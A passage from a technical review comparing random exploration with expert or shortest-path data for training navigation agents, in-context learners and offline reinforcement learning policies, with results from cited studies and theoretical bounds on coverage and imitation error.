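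The researchers replaced the extra shortest paths with random walks that never revisit a viewpoint, and used a trained network to write directions for these walks. The walks took each exit about equally often at 96% of viewpoints. After training on the walks and then on the original human-written examples, the agent succeeded 38.9% of the time in new buildings, compared with 33.8% with extra shortest paths and the same training method, and 32.5% with no extra data. In the training buildings, shortest paths were still slightly better, at 54.0% against 53.0%, and a different training method raised the shortest-path score to 61.6%.

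A map of the training buildings would be useless in a new building, so the random walks more likely helped by removing a shortcut, which made the agent rely more on the directions and on what it saw.

A follow-up paper, *Learning Goal-Oriented Vision-and-Language Navigation with Self-Improving Demonstrations at Scale* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this benefit depends on the task. Its agents learned to find a described object or place without directions. On the REVERIE benchmark, training on random paths and on shortest paths gave the same success rate in new buildings, 50.87%. On SOON, random paths gave 42.18% and shortest paths 46.02%. Training on the agent's own successful searches gave the highest rates, 51.92% on REVERIE and 46.46% on SOON. Those searches entered about four rooms on average, compared with fewer than three for shortest paths.

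The two results are compatible. If the directions describe every turn, any path with matching directions is a good example of how to follow them, but a random path to a spoon doesn't show how to look for one. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) extends the earlier approach by letting the agent stray from the expert's path and then writing new instructions to fit the route it took.

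### Clicking through Wikipedia

In *Learning to Navigate Wikipedia by Taking Random Walks*, Zaheer, Marino and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to imitate every click in random walks over Wikipedia's links, treating the last page of each walk as the goal. They trained on a 2017 copy with about 36 million paragraphs and tested on a 2018 copy with 38 million. Given up to 100 moves, the best versions of the agent reached 96% of targets five random steps away and 92% of those 20 steps away.

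However, agents trained on shortest paths did better than those trained on random walks on a smaller graph of 200,000 paragraphs, with a separate set of paragraphs for testing. Their lead grew with distance.

| Training paths | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 85.3% | 76.4% | 67.5% |
| Shortest paths | 86.7% | 85.0% | 84.6% |

Zaheer and colleagues would have preferred shortest paths throughout and chose random walks because computing shortest paths on the full graph was impractical.

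Skilled data can work here because the agent reads the current page, its links and the target. After a bad click, it reads the new page and continues, so it doesn't have to keep track of where it is. With random vectors in place of the text representations, success on the smaller graph fell from 77% to 17%, close to the 14% from random clicking. The agent had learned which topics tend to lead to which others, and this carried over to pages it had never visited.

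An agent can navigate Wikipedia's links well by comparing text alone. In *Textual understanding boost in the WikiRace* (Ebrahimi, Fuhrman and colleagues, 2025), an agent that always clicked the title most similar to the target's and avoided loops reached every target on a large part of Wikipedia. Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026) found in *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* that similar agents did about as well as the largest open language models that answer without reasoning first.

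Knowledge of links that aren't on the current page seems to matter more for distant targets. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), the best model, Gemini 3.1, won 96% of games that needed three or four clicks but 29% of those that needed seven or eight. Among models without special training in reasoning, those better at telling which pages link to each other won more games.

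Two recent projects for training web agents have moved from random walks to systematic exploration. *MolmoWeb* (2026) explores outwards from a site's home page, replays the paths and has a language model write a suitable goal for each. *AutoSurfer* (2026) argues that random-walk methods sample too little of a site. Both still explore first and choose a goal afterwards.

### What the input leaves to be learned

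Random data helped most where the input gave the network neither its position nor the connections between places.

| Setting | Current position | Connections | Random compared with goal-directed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | Inferred from turns | Learned from many rides | Far better |
| Renamed grids | Inferred from moves | Inferred from the prompt | Seems better, but the tasks differ |
| Listed mazes | Given | Given | Not compared |
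| Buildings, with directions | Visible | Nearby ones visible | Better in new buildings |
| Buildings, search | Visible | Nearby ones visible | Equal or worse |
| Wikipedia | Visible | Outgoing links visible | Worse |

These settings differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, studied a useful intermediate case, in which the agent always observes its position but has to learn the layout of one fixed maze. From random exploration, their model learns how much more likely place $y$ is to follow place $x$ after $\tau$ steps than its overall frequency would suggest:

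$$G(x,y,\tau) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x, \tau)}{p_0(y)}.$$

To plan, the agent picks the move that most increases the estimated chance of reaching the goal. For an idealised random walker that spreads at speed $\alpha$, $-4\alpha\tau\,G$ provably approaches the square of the shortest walkable distance between $x$ and $y$ as $\tau$ shrinks to zero. Random walks therefore contain information about shortest routes even if the walker never takes one.

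A learning method still has to extract that information. After a million random steps in the maze called Large, this planner succeeded on 91% of the standard tasks, while QRL, an offline reinforcement learning method, succeeded on 33%. QRL reached 86% when it trained on expert data.

Kong and colleagues also varied how much of the maze the walk covered, while keeping its length at four million steps. The planner succeeded 9% of the time when the walk was confined to a quarter of the maze, 24% with half, 56% with three-quarters and 92% with all of it. A walk of only 100,000 steps through the whole maze gave 45%, almost twice the success rate from a walk 40 times as long through half of it. Many of the tasks probably required passages outside the confined walks' area, which more steps inside it could not reveal.

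## Does diversity matter when the amount of data is held fixed?

Most of the comparisons so far changed the variety and the amount of data together. Random play supplied far more Othello games than championships did, and random walks supplied far more taxi tokens than shortest routes. Experiments on invented tasks can separate the two because the experimenter chooses how many sources to use and how many sequences to draw from each. These experiments mostly show that variety matters even when the total number of sequences is fixed. But with a fixed total, adding sources means fewer sequences from each. A training set of 128 million sequences can hold 2 million from each of 64 sources or about 3,900 from each of 32,768.

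### A threshold between memorising and generalising

The best-known result of this kind is in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each sequence lists up to 16 random points $x$, each followed by a number $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. The hidden vector $w$ stays the same throughout a sequence, and the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs to predict the next $y$. In the main comparison, every network trained on 128 million new sequences. Each network's vectors came from a fixed list, and the length $M$ of that list varied between networks.

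A network can solve this task by memorising the list. It then predicts with a weighted average of the stored vectors, where vector $w^{(i)}$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Alternatively, it can ignore the list and use ridge regression, which works for any vector:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

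where $X$ and $y$ contain the earlier points and their numbers. Memorising gives the lowest possible training loss but does badly on new vectors.

With up to about 64 vectors, the networks behaved like the memorising method. With longer lists, they did better than that method on new vectors, but their training loss was higher than memorising would have given. Raventós and colleagues then trained the networks on more sequences without adding vectors. The extra training moved the predictions towards memorising when there were 16,384 vectors or fewer, and towards ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. The threshold between these two outcomes was about 2,900 vectors for a network with half as many layers and half the width.

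Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits behind a similar change. Each of their sequences comes from one of $K$ Markov chains with ten symbols, in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. As before, every network had processed the same number of new sequences after a given number of training steps, whatever the value of $K$.

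The network memorises by identifying which chain produced the sequence and retrieving that chain's probabilities from its weights. It generalises by forming an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and looks up what followed them. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised and never formed an induction head. With more chains, it generalised first but later switched to memorising. The switch took longer to happen as the number of chains grew, and Gibson and colleagues extrapolate that it would never happen above about 7,000 chains.

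The lower threshold is the result of a race. An induction head takes about the same time to form for any number of chains, whereas memorising takes longer when there are more of them. Gibson and colleagues describe the network's prediction as a mixture of two circuits,

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training raises $\vartheta$ when circuit $a$ predicts better, and the circuit with the larger share also gets larger updates, so a small early lead can decide the outcome. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each sequence's chain, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold tenfold.

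The upper threshold seems to reflect a limit on what the network can store and retrieve. Seven thousand chains contain 630,000 independent probabilities, about seven times the network's roughly 90,000 weights. Ninety-four chains contain fewer than 8,500, so a lack of storage can't explain the lower threshold.

A model therefore needs more training time and storage to memorise more varied data, while the amount it needs to learn the general rule stays about the same. Beyond some level of variety, learning the rule takes less time and storage than memorising.

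### More variety or less repetition?

The effect might come from having more tasks or from having fewer examples of each. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tried to separate these explanations. They trained networks on dice rolls, regression problems and Markov chains. In each case, three main tasks supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of minor tasks shared the other 10%. As the number of minor tasks grew, the networks moved from memorising to generalising.

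When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per minor task fixed instead, this shift disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network up to 16 times wider or training it longer only delayed the shift. They conclude that the amount of data per task, not the network's capacity, causes the shift.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Raventós and colleagues that, above their threshold, more examples per task improved generalisation. Repetition may help a network memorise only while it has the capacity to store all the tasks, a limit that Yan and colleagues may never have reached. Either way, spreading a fixed amount of data over more tasks should discourage memorising, because it reduces repetition. But if a data set grows in variety and volume together, the extra variety may not discourage memorising until the network can no longer store all the tasks.

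A model that generalises better can also do worse on its training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) kept the number of training prompts at 1.2 million while raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192. This narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks for both kinds of learner in the study. For the learner that could not adapt its features to the data, the gap narrowed partly because it did worse on familiar tasks.

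Variety can even increase memorisation. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), image-style generators were trained on equal numbers of 3D objects from 16 to 100 classes, and those trained on more classes copied their training objects moderately more. One plausible reason is that variety favours a general rule only if one rule covers all the data. An induction head can predict a hundred different Markov chains, but a hundred classes of object may have less in common.

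### Habits that give the answer away

Instead of learning the rule, a model can memorise a list of tasks. If it trains on expert games, it can also predict moves from the players' habits without tracking the board. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied a simple version of this problem. Each of their prompts shows one example of a pattern and the start of another. In "k p p r s", the example "k p p" has the form ABB, so the next token should be s. In "k p k r s", the example "k p k" has the form ABA, so the next token should be r.

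To test whether the network represents the pattern separately from the tokens, Li and Webb averaged its activations at the end of many ABA examples, and did the same for ABB examples. They then added the difference between the two averages to the network's activations on new prompts. The flip rate is the share of these prompts for which the network then gives the answer for the other pattern. They varied the training data in four ways.

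| What changed | From | To | Flip rate | Distinct training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 200 | 100,000 | About 0% to 100% | Not fixed |
| Tokens restricted to one role | 100% | 0% | About 0% to 98% | 5 million |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 0% to nearly 100% | 2 million |
| Number of patterns | 2 | 10 | 5% to 95% | 2 million |

The first row changes the amount of data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The other three rows hold the number of prompts fixed but not the amount of training, because Li and Webb measured the flip rate when each network first reached 95% accuracy. The last row also confounds variety with pattern length, because the ten patterns are five tokens long, while ABA and ABB have three.

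The vocabulary result shows how diversity can differ from coverage. Fifty tokens allow about 11 million prompts, and the training set contained nearly a fifth of them. With 500 tokens, it contained fewer than one in 60,000. The 500-token network still learned to separate the pattern from the tokens, while the 50-token network failed to do so despite its far better coverage.

That failure was temporary. With 50 tokens, the network first relied on simple token statistics, which also worked on new prompts. Its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps as it had needed to become accurate. A network with 0.5 million parameters instead of 86 million skipped this stage and had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it was accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. The lower threshold for smaller networks in the regression experiments fits this explanation.

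Of these manipulations, restricting each token to one role is the most like expert play. When every token always plays A or always plays B, a network can learn the roles without comparing tokens, just as a taxi network can learn sensible turns without tracking the car. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed near its maximum at every level of restriction. But when Li and Webb swapped the roles at test time, networks trained on 100 fully restricted tokens failed. Networks trained with a large enough vocabulary passed this test even when every token had a fixed role, presumably because learning thousands of separate roles was harder than learning the pattern.

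The same held for a network with no attention at all, so the effect is not peculiar to transformers.

### Variety in the part that has to generalise

A data set can contain many different sentences and still lack the variety a network needs. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained transformers to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training data, phrases such as "a cat on a mat" appeared only as objects, as in "Mary saw a cat on a mat". The test sentences used them as subjects.

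Moisio and colleagues added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, one after another, but never the tested combination.

| Training data | Accuracy on the new subjects |
|---|---|
| Original structures, with more sentences | 1.7% |
| + phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| + the same kind of phrase as objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses | 55.4% |
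| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two invented noun-phrase structures | 92.4% |

These additions made the data set 60% larger. As a control, Moisio and colleagues made the original set 60% larger by swapping words in its sentences. Accuracy fell from 2.1% to 1.7%, so volume does not explain the gain. There is no sharp threshold, and adding verb tenses, the step that added variety outside noun phrases, made a difference well within the variation between runs.

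Their experiments on SCAN, in which networks translate commands into action sequences, control the amount of training more tightly. All but one of the 120 training sets had between 440,000 and 468,000 tokens, and every network trained for 15,000 steps. Accuracy on an unfamiliar verb or structure rose from 0–3% to 60–90% as the training data included more items of the same type.

The effect of adding another type of variety depended on how many extra verbs the data had. With 10 extra verbs, adding 90 verb-phrase structures raised accuracy on an unfamiliar verb from 3% to 14%. With 90 extra verbs, adding the same structures lowered accuracy from 93% to 76%, because each verb then had fewer examples.

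This may be why noisy taxi routes, which added variety but few wrong turns, helped so little with detours.

### Several tasks on one map

The questions in the training data can also vary while the world stays the same. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, identified only by random numbers. The seven tasks included finding the distance between two cities and the angle formed by three. The networks never received coordinates, but when each was trained on just one task, linear probes could recover the coordinates accurately for six of the seven tasks.

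The coordinates were readable, but different tasks produced differently shaped maps. Park compared the maps with a score that is 1 when two networks arrange the cities in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. The score was as low as 0.48 between networks trained on different single tasks, but always above 0.84 between networks trained on two tasks each, averaging about 0.85 for those with no task in common. Adding a third task made little difference in the later layers. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a world map was recognisable without a probe, in the directions along which activations varied most.

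Every network processed 42 million rows, but the data set had one million distinct rows per task, so a one-task network was trained on each row 42 times and a two-task network 21 times. Park plausibly attributes the similarity to the variety of tasks, but a one-task network trained on 2 million distinct rows would be a fairer comparison with the two-task network.

This is diversity of tasks rather than states. Even with one task, a million rows include each city hundreds of times, so extra tasks don't introduce new cities. They seem to make the map more regular, and they can make a hard task learnable. Models failed to learn whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but succeeded when trained on it alongside any other task. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation from a simplified setting, in which a network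 first learns the structure that tasks share and then learns what is specific to each task much faster.

Networks with a regular map could not always extend it to new cities. When Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by further training, the errors in their decoded positions were nearly ten times as large if that training included the distance task as when it did not. A network trained with those cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so the errors were not due to their location.

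The joint probe of Balogh and Jelasity is the nearest equivalent in chess to Park's extra tasks. It made the board easier to read but hardly changed how often the networks made legal moves. Varied tasks may therefore improve a network's map without making the network rely on it for any particular task.

### Why the thresholds do not carry over to games

The thresholds of 94 chains or 16,000 regression vectors don't predict how many games or routes a network needs. The networks in those experiments were trained on many hidden rules and could memorise a list of them. Every Othello game follows the same rules and every taxi ride uses the same map, so $K$ has no obvious counterpart.

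The shortest-route taxi network also generalised to new trips rather than just memorising its routes, but its method failed after a wrong turn. Training on more shortest routes would not penalise that method, whereas training on routes with wrong turns would.

A similar threshold is more likely in the small grids with renamed cells. The planning network's training walks followed only a few hundred routes, so learning each one separately may have been easier than learning how moves combine. Varying the number of routes while holding the number of prompts fixed would test this. Comparing random and human chess games doesn't isolate the effect of diversity as well, because changing the player also changes the positions, the length of the games and the moves to predict.

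## What coverage does offline reinforcement learning need, and when are expert demonstrations enough?

The theory of offline reinforcement learning gives a more direct way to judge whether a data set is varied enough, because it compares the data with their intended use.

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to use a fixed record of past behaviour to learn which actions earn reward. Each entry in the record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent can't test an action that the record leaves out.

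Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use such a record. It ignores the rewards and trains a network to predict the recorded action in each state. Next-token training on expert games or shortest routes is a form of behaviour cloning, except that the input is the list of earlier moves instead of the state.

### One policy or every policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure how well a data set covers one particular policy. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data with that state and action. The concentrability of $\pi$ is the smallest number $C^\pi$ for which

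$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Suppose the data come from a driver who goes north at one corner 99% of the time, east 0.5% and west 0.5%. Another driver reaches this corner equally often but always goes west. The second driver goes west there 200 times as often as the first, so the second driver's concentrability is at least 200. If the first driver never went west there, the concentrability would be infinite.

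A policy's own data always give a concentrability of 1, the lowest possible value, so expert data are ideal for copying the expert. The same data have infinite concentrability for any policy that sometimes reaches a state the expert never reaches, or takes an action the expert never takes in a state they share.

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter measure, the largest value over all policies:

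$$C = \max_\pi C^\pi.$$

For $C$ to be small, the data must include a fair share of everything that any policy could do. Chen and Jiang analyse fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly improves its estimates of the future reward from each action. Under certain conditions on the set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible estimates, the algorithm comes within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the maximum possible reward of the best policy, with probability $1-\delta$, if the number of examples is of the order of

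$$n = \frac{C \ln(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. Doubling $C$ doubles the data requirement.

This is often more coverage than an agent needs. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between two options, where most of the data show the good one. Learning to pick the good option should be easy, but $C$ can be huge because its definition also includes the policy that always picks the bad one.

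### Pessimism

An agent that needs only one good policy can do without full coverage if it lowers its value estimates for whatever is rare in the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues show why this caution is needed with an example. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the others appears once in the data and happens to give 1, an agent that picks the action with the highest average reward will choose it, even when the best action makes up over 90% of the data.

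Their remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as an action appears more often. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

$$\hat r(a) - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{A}|/\delta)}{2N(a)}},$$

where $\hat r(a)$ is the average reward from action $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of times it appears, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Suppose there are two actions and 1,000 examples, 999 of them of the best action, and $\delta$ is 1/1,000. The best action scores 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44, while the lucky one scores 1 − 2.04 = −1.04.

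Pessimism makes coverage of the best policy sufficient. If $C^*$ is the concentrability of the best policy, $S$ the number of states and $N$ the number of examples, the expected loss of reward in problems with a single choice per episode is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 states and 10,000 examples, this is 0.01 for pure expert data and 0.11 when $C^*$ is 2. For an agent that only has to act well, expert data are better than broad data, even though they contain less information about the world.

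Rashidinejad and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, methods that learn a policy directly did better on near-expert data, while methods that learn a world model did better on randomly collected data.

### Random does not mean broad

Random behaviour can leave most of a world unexplored. For example, a task might have 20 steps and two buttons, with only one sequence of presses that earns a reward and a dead end after any wrong press. An agent that presses at random succeeds about once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, tries. A dataset of that many tries has a 37% chance of containing no success. The concentrability of the successful policy is also 1,048,576, because the policy always makes the correct final press, which appears in the random data only once in that many tries on average.

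A single expert demonstration shows the whole sequence. Systematic exploration is also fast if the agent can recognise the dead end. After each failure, it knows the correct button for one more step, so it needs at most 21 tries. Random behaviour has no tendency to return to the furthest point reached and continue from there.

In other worlds, no data set can provide good coverage. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different final state, and one final state gives a reward slightly more often than the rest. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 final states. In any data set, at least one of them gets no more than 1/1,048,576 of the data, so $C$ is at least 1,048,576. Low concentrability therefore depends on the world as well as the behaviour policy. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point with a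 policy that never opens doors, which may explore several rooms thoroughly if the doors are already open but never leaves the first room if they are closed.

Chess and street maps fall between these extremes. Many sequences lead to the same position or corner, so coverage is easier than in the tree, but random behaviour still rarely reaches deep openings or distant destinations. For chess, the task with the buttons suggests following an expert game to some position and playing random moves from there.

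### Exploring before the goal is known

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies how to collect data that works for any goal. The agent first explores without rewards. It then receives one or more goals and must find a good policy for each without collecting more data.

Their method works in three steps:

1. For each state and each time step, the agent gets a reward only for being in that state at that time, and an existing learning algorithm finds policies that reach it.
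2. The method changes these policies so that they act at random once they arrive.
3. The agent repeatedly picks one of the policies at random, follows it and records what happens.

The resulting data cover every state that some policy can reach with reasonable probability. No policy visits any of these states more than $2SAH$ times as often as it appears in the data, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. The 20-step task has two actions and 21 states, counting the dead end, so the factor is 1,680, compared with 1,048,576 for random presses.

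An agent needs more exploration to prepare for every goal than to prepare for one. Jin and colleagues prove that, in a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of exploratory episodes has to grow with $S^2A$, whereas it grows with $SA$ if the agent knows the goal in advance. One way to understand the extra factor of $S$ is that a full table of the world contains $S \times A \times S$ transition probabilities, and a goal chosen later may depend on any of them.

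The extra data is not always needed. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a variant in which only $N$ goals matter and the data needed grows with $SA\log N$. In worlds whose transitions and rewards are linear in a set of known features, no extra data is needed, as the title of *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) states. Chess and street maps are also easier in one respect, because an action taken from a given position always has the same result, so one example is enough to show where it leads.

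### How errors compound

Expert data can be insufficient even for imitating the expert, because the agent's mistakes may take it to states the expert never visited. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that if a policy trained to copy the expert makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, it can make up to about $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. This is because the first mistake has a probability of about $\epsilon$ at each step, and in the worst case the policy then makes a mistake at every remaining step.

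Suppose a cloned driver has an error rate of 1%. Over 60 turns, it makes 0.6 mistakes on average if it recovers immediately, but about 15 if it never does. Over 120 turns, the figures are 1.2 and about 51.

Ross and colleagues also show that a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the states *it* visits falls short of the expert by at most $uT\epsilon$ in total, where $u$ is the largest shortfall that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. On a street grid, $u$ is usually small, because a good driver can recover from a wrong turn in a few blocks.

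Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects data from those states. It first trains a policy on expert demonstrations. Then it repeatedly runs the latest policy, asks the expert what to do in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data, and trains a new policy on all the data.

In a kart-racing game, a simple linear controller learned to steer from the screen image by imitating a human expert. Adding more expert laps did not reduce falls off the track, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. After 15 rounds with one lap of data each, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off. An earlier method that also mixed in the learner's own behaviour produced one that still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

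Something similar happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the player trained to copy it had no examples of standing right next to one and often got stuck there. More demonstrations did not help. A player trained with DAgger learned to get free and travelled about 3,000 units on average, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

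The gain was much smaller on handwritten words, where the learner used its guess for one letter to help identify the next. Ordinary training got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, because the image of the next letter stays the same. Errors compound badly only when they change most of the learner's input.

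DAgger adds new positions to the training data, but gives only the expert's choice in each one. It complements Balogh and Jelasity's legal-move training, which adds legal moves to the existing positions. A network trained on taxi routes could benefit from both, since it has to identify which streets exist at corners it reaches by mistake.

### When cloning avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning often avoids the quadratic penalty without new data. They consider $n$ expert demonstrations of $H$ steps each, total rewards between 0 and $R$, and a learner that chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies. The standard analysis bounds the loss of reward by roughly $RH\log|\Pi|/n$. If each step can earn up to 1 point, $R$ equals $H$, so the bound grows with $H^2$.

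Their result applies to cloning with the logarithmic loss, the same loss as in next-token training. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, then with probability $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J(\pi^\star)$ and $J(\hat\pi)$ are the expected rewards of the expert and the clone. The bound has no separate factor of $H$, so it grows only linearly with length when each step can earn a point.

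The proof counts whole trajectories instead of steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during a trajectory. Until the first disagreement they act identically and visit the same states, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The clone loses no reward on a trajectory without a disagreement and at most $R$ on any other, so its expected loss of reward is at most $R\rho$. Foster and colleagues show that training with the logarithmic loss reduces $\rho$ in proportion to $\log|\Pi|/n$.

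This is consistent with the earlier bound, which starts from the average error per step. With 60 steps and an average error of 1%, the mistakes could fill every step of 1% of trajectories or occur once each in 60% of them. The quadratic penalty arises in the second case, and the new analysis limits how often it can occur.

The linear growth depends on several conditions:

- The set of possible policies has to include the expert. Otherwise the loss can again grow with $RH$, depending on how the learner's best policy falls short.
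- The policy must share its parameters across steps, as transformers do. If it learns each step separately, the quadratic penalty returns.
- If the expert sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with $H^2$ even for methods like DAgger, unless single actions make little difference to the final reward.

Asking the expert for help can still be useful in other ways. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict but its corrections at the second step are easy to learn. DAgger can learn the corrections from a few episodes, while cloning needs many demonstrations to imitate the first step.

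They tested the theory by training clones on demonstrations of different lengths, with rewards scaled so that longer episodes did not earn more total reward. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking robot, and in the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's loss did not grow as the demonstrations got longer. The clones had the same architecture as the experts, which guaranteed that the first condition held.

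By contrast, the loss increased with length on a task with three kinds of brackets, where the network had to close all open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert becoming more complex, and the weights of the expert network support that explanation. Of their tasks, this is most like tracking a game, since the correct next bracket depends on a hidden state that the network has to work out from the sequence.

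Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only trajectories that the clone produces. In a detour test, someone else chooses some of the moves, so the argument that clone and expert visit the same states no longer applies. This fits the results for the taxi network trained on shortest routes, which handled ordinary trips but not detours. In chess, the guarantee also assumes the same kind of opponent as in the training games, because the opponent's replies are part of the clone's environment.

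### Experiments with data of different quality

*D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used set of offline benchmarks. For simulated robots, the "random" data come from a network with random initial weights, and the "medium" data come from a partly trained one. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports that the partly trained network reaches about a third of the expert's performance. "Medium-replay" contains everything the agent did in training until it reached the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of expert and weaker data.

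The table shows results for HalfCheetah, a running robot. A score of 0 corresponds to uniformly random actions and 100 to the expert. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a pessimistic method that gives low values to actions the data don't support.

| Data | Steps | Cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 million | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Medium | 1 million | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| Medium-replay | 101,000 | 38.4 | 46.2 |
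| Medium-expert | 2 million | 35.8 | 62.4 |

Cloning random behaviour produces more random behaviour, while CQL can use the rewards to learn something better. The replay data gave slightly better results than the medium data with about a tenth of the steps, perhaps because they include many different attempts at running. But the difference is only about two points, and each score is an average of three runs.

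Random data were much less useful for the other two robots. CQL scored 10.8 for the one-legged Hopper and 7.0 for Walker2d. HalfCheetah's attempts continue whatever it does, but Hopper's and Walker2d's end when they fall over. Their random data therefore probably contain little except the first moments of each attempt, as in the 20-step task.

Expert demonstrations were enough for cloning in some tasks but not in others. Fu and colleagues also tested a simulated hand with 25 human demonstrations per task and with large data sets from a trained expert network. In the hammering task, cloning scored 1.5 with the human demonstrations and 125.6 with the expert data. The data sets also differ in source, and a person's behaviour may be harder for a network to imitate than another network's. With the large expert sets, cloning beat CQL at hammering and moving a ball, but CQL did better at opening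 a door (101.5 against 34.9) and twirling a pen (107.0 against 85.1).

Other tasks test whether an agent can combine parts of different routes. If the data include a route from A to B and another from B to C, the agent should be able to go from A to C. In a medium-sized maze, a four-legged robot trained by cloning never reached the goal, while one trained with CQL scored 61.2 on one data set and 53.7 on another. Combining the routes requires recognising that both pass through B, the same ability that compression measures in a taxi network. This is easier for the robot because it observes its position directly.

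*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* measures coverage instead of relying on labels such as "medium". In its 6,750 training runs across six environments, variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), which don't limit how far the learned policy departs from the data, needed high coverage to find a good policy. Methods that keep the policy close to the data worked well with high coverage, high-quality behaviour or some of each. When the behaviour was good, cloning was competitive with the best offline methods.

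*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found a similar contrast. DQN was unreliable on high-reward data with poor coverage and improved substantially when the researchers enforced coverage. CQL gained little, because it already avoided actions that the data did not support. How much coverage an agent needs therefore depends on the learning method as well as the goal.

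Several studies nevertheless found coverage more important than quality. In *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which deals with very large groups of interacting agents, performance correlated strongly with coverage and only weakly with quality, except when the data was purely expert or purely random. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance generally improved with coverage, even when the extra data contained worse actions. The main difficulty was often choosing well in the states the agent met during testing, so the paper recommends broad coverage, particularly around states a good policy would visit.

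*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* explains that coverage mattered more than quality in its scheduling problems because every schedule takes the same number of steps and the reward at each step reflects exactly how much that choice adds to the total time. A random schedule therefore always reaches the end, and its rewards show how much time each choice added. The 20-step task has neither property, so random data are nearly useless there.

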